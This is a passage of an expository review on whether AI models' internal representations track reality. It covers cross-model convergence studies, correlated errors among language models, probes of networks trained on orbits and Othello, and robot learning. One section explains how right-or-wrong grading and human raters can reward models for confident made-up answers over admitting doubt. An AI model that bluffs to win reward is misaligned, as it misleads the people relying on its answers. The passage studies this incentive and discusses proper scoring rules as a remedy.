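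Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because they test for different things. The ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer together than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger test requires finer agreement. They also find a problem with the correction for chance matches. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, similarity of overall arrangement rose with model size (a trend of 0.68), but correcting the best score across layers changed the trend to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend stayed positive. They conclude that convergence in overall arrangement is still possible.

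*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues' contrast mixes two distinctions: whether a measure covers near or distant items, and whether it compares relations or exact distances. The study reports agreement on relations across a whole set of items, using the shortest network of links that connects them all. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by an image network and a language network joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the evidence about neighbours.

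The quality of the captions also affects whether better language models agree more with image models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer match image models better as their scores on reasoning tests improve. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found the same weak trend with short, noisy captions. With careful human descriptions, the correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with an image model rose to 0.66. It was still 0.59 after another model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematical problems, which depend less on what things look like.

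With good descriptions, separately trained image and language networks scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for networks of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used sets of 1,024 pairs, so their result does not show that the networks agree on the fine details that Koepke and colleagues tested.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that whether two networks' representations agree depends on which differences we ignore. If we can combine one network's units in any linear way before comparing it with another, we can make almost any two networks match when there are more units than test items. Networks of different designs will generally fail to match if we require the distances between test items to be identical. The evidence best supports agreement about broad kinds of thing, which would favor the view that models track the world if agreement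 were a sign of truth.

### Agreement without truth

Networks that predict the energy of materials and molecules are a good test of whether representations track the world, because their predictions can be compared with reference values. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 59 scientific models. Some read chemical formulas as text, some received the positions of atoms, and others worked with proteins. On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. The representations of inaccurate models also differed from each other.

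On large, unfamiliar molecules, however, nearly all the models performed poorly. Their representations still contained nearly the same information, and all lacked features the models needed. Models with similar architectures resembled each other most, whereas on familiar materials the similarity depended more on training data. A researcher who saw only that the models agreed about these molecules might have taken their agreement as a sign that they were right.

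Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

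This makes a second opinion less informative. In the table, two models each answer 80 per cent of four-choice questions correctly.

| How the models' errors are related | Both wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and wrong answers are random | 4% | 98% |
| Errors are independent, but wrong answers match 60% of the time | 4% | 96% |
| Errors often fall on the same questions, and wrong answers match 60% of the time | 12% | 91% |

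Two models can give the same wrong answer without sharing a false picture of the world. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and some answer keys contain mistakes. The test's format can matter too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on a single model.

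Forecasting seems to offer a cleaner comparison, because the answers are not yet known when people write the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. But these figures do not mean much without a baseline, such as the correlations for human forecasters who had never read each other's work. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If one forecaster always said 50 per cent and another 30 per cent, their errors would have a correlation of 1, because both would vary only with the outcome.

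Philosophers have also objected on more general grounds to inferring from models' agreement that they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations match but finds no good reason to explain this by a deeper reality behind the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence cannot show that models represent reality unless something determines what their states are about. As in the earlier example of the kangaroo and the wallaby, if two models respond in the same way to both animals, their agreement does not show whether they have mistaken a wallaby for a kangaroo or have a single category for both.

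### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Since agreement is weak evidence, an optimist might appeal to success. A model that predicts the world well, the thought goes, must have an accurate model of it inside. The motion of planets shows why this need not be so. If we observe a planet on a circular orbit at regular intervals and measure its position from the sun, each of its coordinates follows the rule

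xₜ₊₁ = 2 cos θ · xₜ − xₜ₋₁,

where θ is the angle it moves through between observations. If θ is 60 degrees, 2 cos θ is 1, and a coordinate that starts at 1 and then 0.5 continues −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. Anyone can work out θ from earlier positions and then predict the orbit indefinitely without knowing about mass or gravity. A ball whirling steadily on a string follows the same rule, though the force on it is quite different.

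Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network had learned more than such a rule. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict where planets would go, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then used a few examples labelled with the gravitational force on a planet to train it to predict the force elsewhere. Someone who had worked out Newton's law from the orbits would need very few examples. The network's predictions instead fitted a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems.

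A small planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the size of the force on it from the orbit alone. This does not make the test unfair to the network, because the force on any one planet should still fall with the square of its distance from the sun, and a network that had learned Newton's law would have had only the mass left to learn. A better defence is that the network might represent something useful about gravity in a form that further training on a few examples of forces does not bring out.

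Vafa and colleagues therefore used a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers created many tasks by randomly assigning each board a 0 or a 1. They trained copies of a network on a few examples of each task, then checked its predictions for other games. If the network had learned to represent a game as a series of boards, it should treat two sequences alike whenever they end in the same position and usually distinguish sequences that end in different positions. The networks did this only weakly. They tended to treat boards alike if the same moves were legal next, even when the pieces were in different places. The networks had learned to predict legal moves, so they grouped boards by what mattered for that task, much as Hoffman's interface animals grouped amounts by payoff.

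Earlier experiments on Othello had seemed to show that a network does represent the board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. This didn't show that the network used that information. The activity may contain several descriptions of the game, and Vafa and colleagues point out that a readout can't show which of them produces the network's answers. To test whether the network used the board position, Li and colleagues changed the activity so that it stood for a different board. The network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game.

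The two results are compatible if the network uses a representation of the board to work out legal moves but does not rely on it when learning a new task. Changing the network's inner state shows that it uses the representation in one task, while training it on other tasks shows how widely it uses that representation. Similarly, an owl could have an accurate map that it uses to strike at mice but not to find its way home.

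### Reward in place of fitness

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. This is the part of a model's development most like natural selection, and the reward may depend little on whether the outputs are true.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse a common way of grading answers, in which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3, while admitting doubt scores 0. Admitting doubt is therefore never the best policy under this rule, and Kalai and colleagues review the influential benchmarks that use it. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 +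 c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

Human judges can make the problem worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people often prefer fluent, confident answers to hesitant ones. A model trained to please them can therefore get a higher reward for a plausible made-up answer than for "I don't know." The reward depends on how an answer looks to a person, much as the payoff in Hoffman's games depends on what suits the animal.

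Reward can also favour accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts right-or-wrong grading with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a model that states its real chance of being right. One such rule uses the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance is p, the expected penalty is

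p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.21 if it says so and 0.70 if it claims to be certain. An animal has no one to set its payoffs in this way, but developers can choose theirs.

None of this establishes that reward makes a model's inner states less accurate. The mouse that runs from every shadow might correctly represent a small risk of a cat, and a model that guesses when it is 30 per cent sure might represent its own doubt just as well. The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem is mainly about decisions, so it leaves the same question open. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that, before the later stages of training, the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Afterwards the match was noticeably worse. The later training had changed how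 confidently the model answered, but we can't tell from this whether it had also changed what the model represented about the questions themselves.

Studies of the insides of networks give mixed evidence on how much later training changes what a model has learned. In 2025 Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning had changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the connection strengths in the language models they examined. This suggests that much of what a model learned from text survives, although a small change in the right place can have a large effect. Training for a single purpose can have a clearer effect. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, an image model that had learned from pictures paired with text, agreed less with language models after further training to sort pictures into fixed categories. Reward for a narrow task might do something similar, though CLIP's further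 training used labels rather than reward. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models did not follow the earlier trend towards agreement with image models, whether or not they had been through later training, so reward does not seem to be the cause.

### What cameras, robots and interaction add

A camera records details that people rarely put into words, such as the exact pose of a car. A model trained on images can represent these details, but its representations do not automatically agree with those learned from text. When Koepke and colleagues compared language models with networks trained on video and on sound, agreement about which items were close neighbours again fell as the set of items grew. Huh and colleagues are more hopeful about connecting one sense with another. They cite the children who gained sight late and soon learned to match what they saw with what they had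 felt by touch. If two senses arrange things in similar ways, a learner should need only a little shared experience to link them.

A model trained on video still only observes and does not act. World models, as engineers use the term, go further and predict how a scene will change, often given a particular action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) proposes that any sufficiently capable models of the same environment should converge, and reports some evidence for this, along with limits that depend on architecture. It used DINO-WM, which predicts changes in the features that an already trained image network extracts from a scene. If the models being compared share that image network, some of their agreement comes from the network rather than from learning how the environment works.

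Recordings of a robot's actions can mislead a model even if every measurement is correct. Suppose that a box moves a distance equal to the force of a push divided by the weight of the box. A human operator makes the robot push heavy boxes, of weight 2, with a force of 2, and light boxes, of weight 1, with a force of 1. Every box moves 1 unit. A network that can't tell the weights apart by sight will learn to predict that pushing harder makes no difference. If the robot instead chooses the force at random, it will sometimes push a light box with a force of 2, and the box will move twice as far. Random pushes help because their force doesn't depend on the box, so having a body gives the robot no such advantage if it only repeats what the operator would have done.

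Interaction also revives the pessimist's worry that a body determines what its owner can learn. A robot with a weak arm never learns how the heaviest boxes behave. Its designers decide what it can sense and what counts as success, and they may well reward it for moving boxes but not for learning how much the boxes weigh. Robots also have much less experience in common than language models do. Huh and colleagues observed in 2024 that robotics lacked a standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because slow and expensive hardware limited the amount and variety of data. Robots with different bodies need to represent different things accurately, so less agreement among them does not necessarily mean that their representations are wrong.

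### Tests that would justify trust

No single test can show that a model's representation is accurate, because each one misses a different kind of error. Changing an inner state, as Li and colleagues did, can show that a network uses it. To test whether a robot represents the weight of a box, for example, researchers could alter the state they think stands for weight and see whether the robot pushes harder. They should also change the box's weight without changing its appearance, and see whether the state changes after the robot tries to lift the box. But an animal whose pebble and beetle states are swapped could pass both parts of this test, because it uses its states consistently and they vary reliably with the world. The test would catch the swap only if researchers could use something other than the states themselves to determine which one means "beetle".

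Testing a model in new conditions can expose errors that stay hidden as long as familiar cues go together, but not all new conditions will do this. A robot that has learned that force makes no difference will still predict correctly in a new warehouse if the same operator controls it there, but it will fail when someone pushes a light box hard. Researchers should therefore look for situations in which rival accounts of the data predict different results, as moving a stone into the shade did for sunlight and the two powers. A single failure is not a reason to abandon a model entirely, since it may be accurate within a smaller range. The scientific models were useful for familiar materials even though they did badly on large molecules.

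Independent measurement is the most direct check on truth, provided it isn't subject to the same source of error. The prism-reared owl's hearing agreed with its sight, but a tape measure on the floor, which prisms don't affect, would have shown that both were wrong. A second language model trained on much the same text may catch an isolated error, but it is a poor check on a mistake repeated throughout that text, just as the owl's hearing was a poor check on its sight.

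Even a good reference may differ from the quantity we care about. Edamadaka and colleagues used energies from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are approximations, and different training sets had used different versions of these calculations. A network that closely matches these energies has learned to reproduce the calculation. To find out whether it is also right about a new material, someone has to make the material and measure it.
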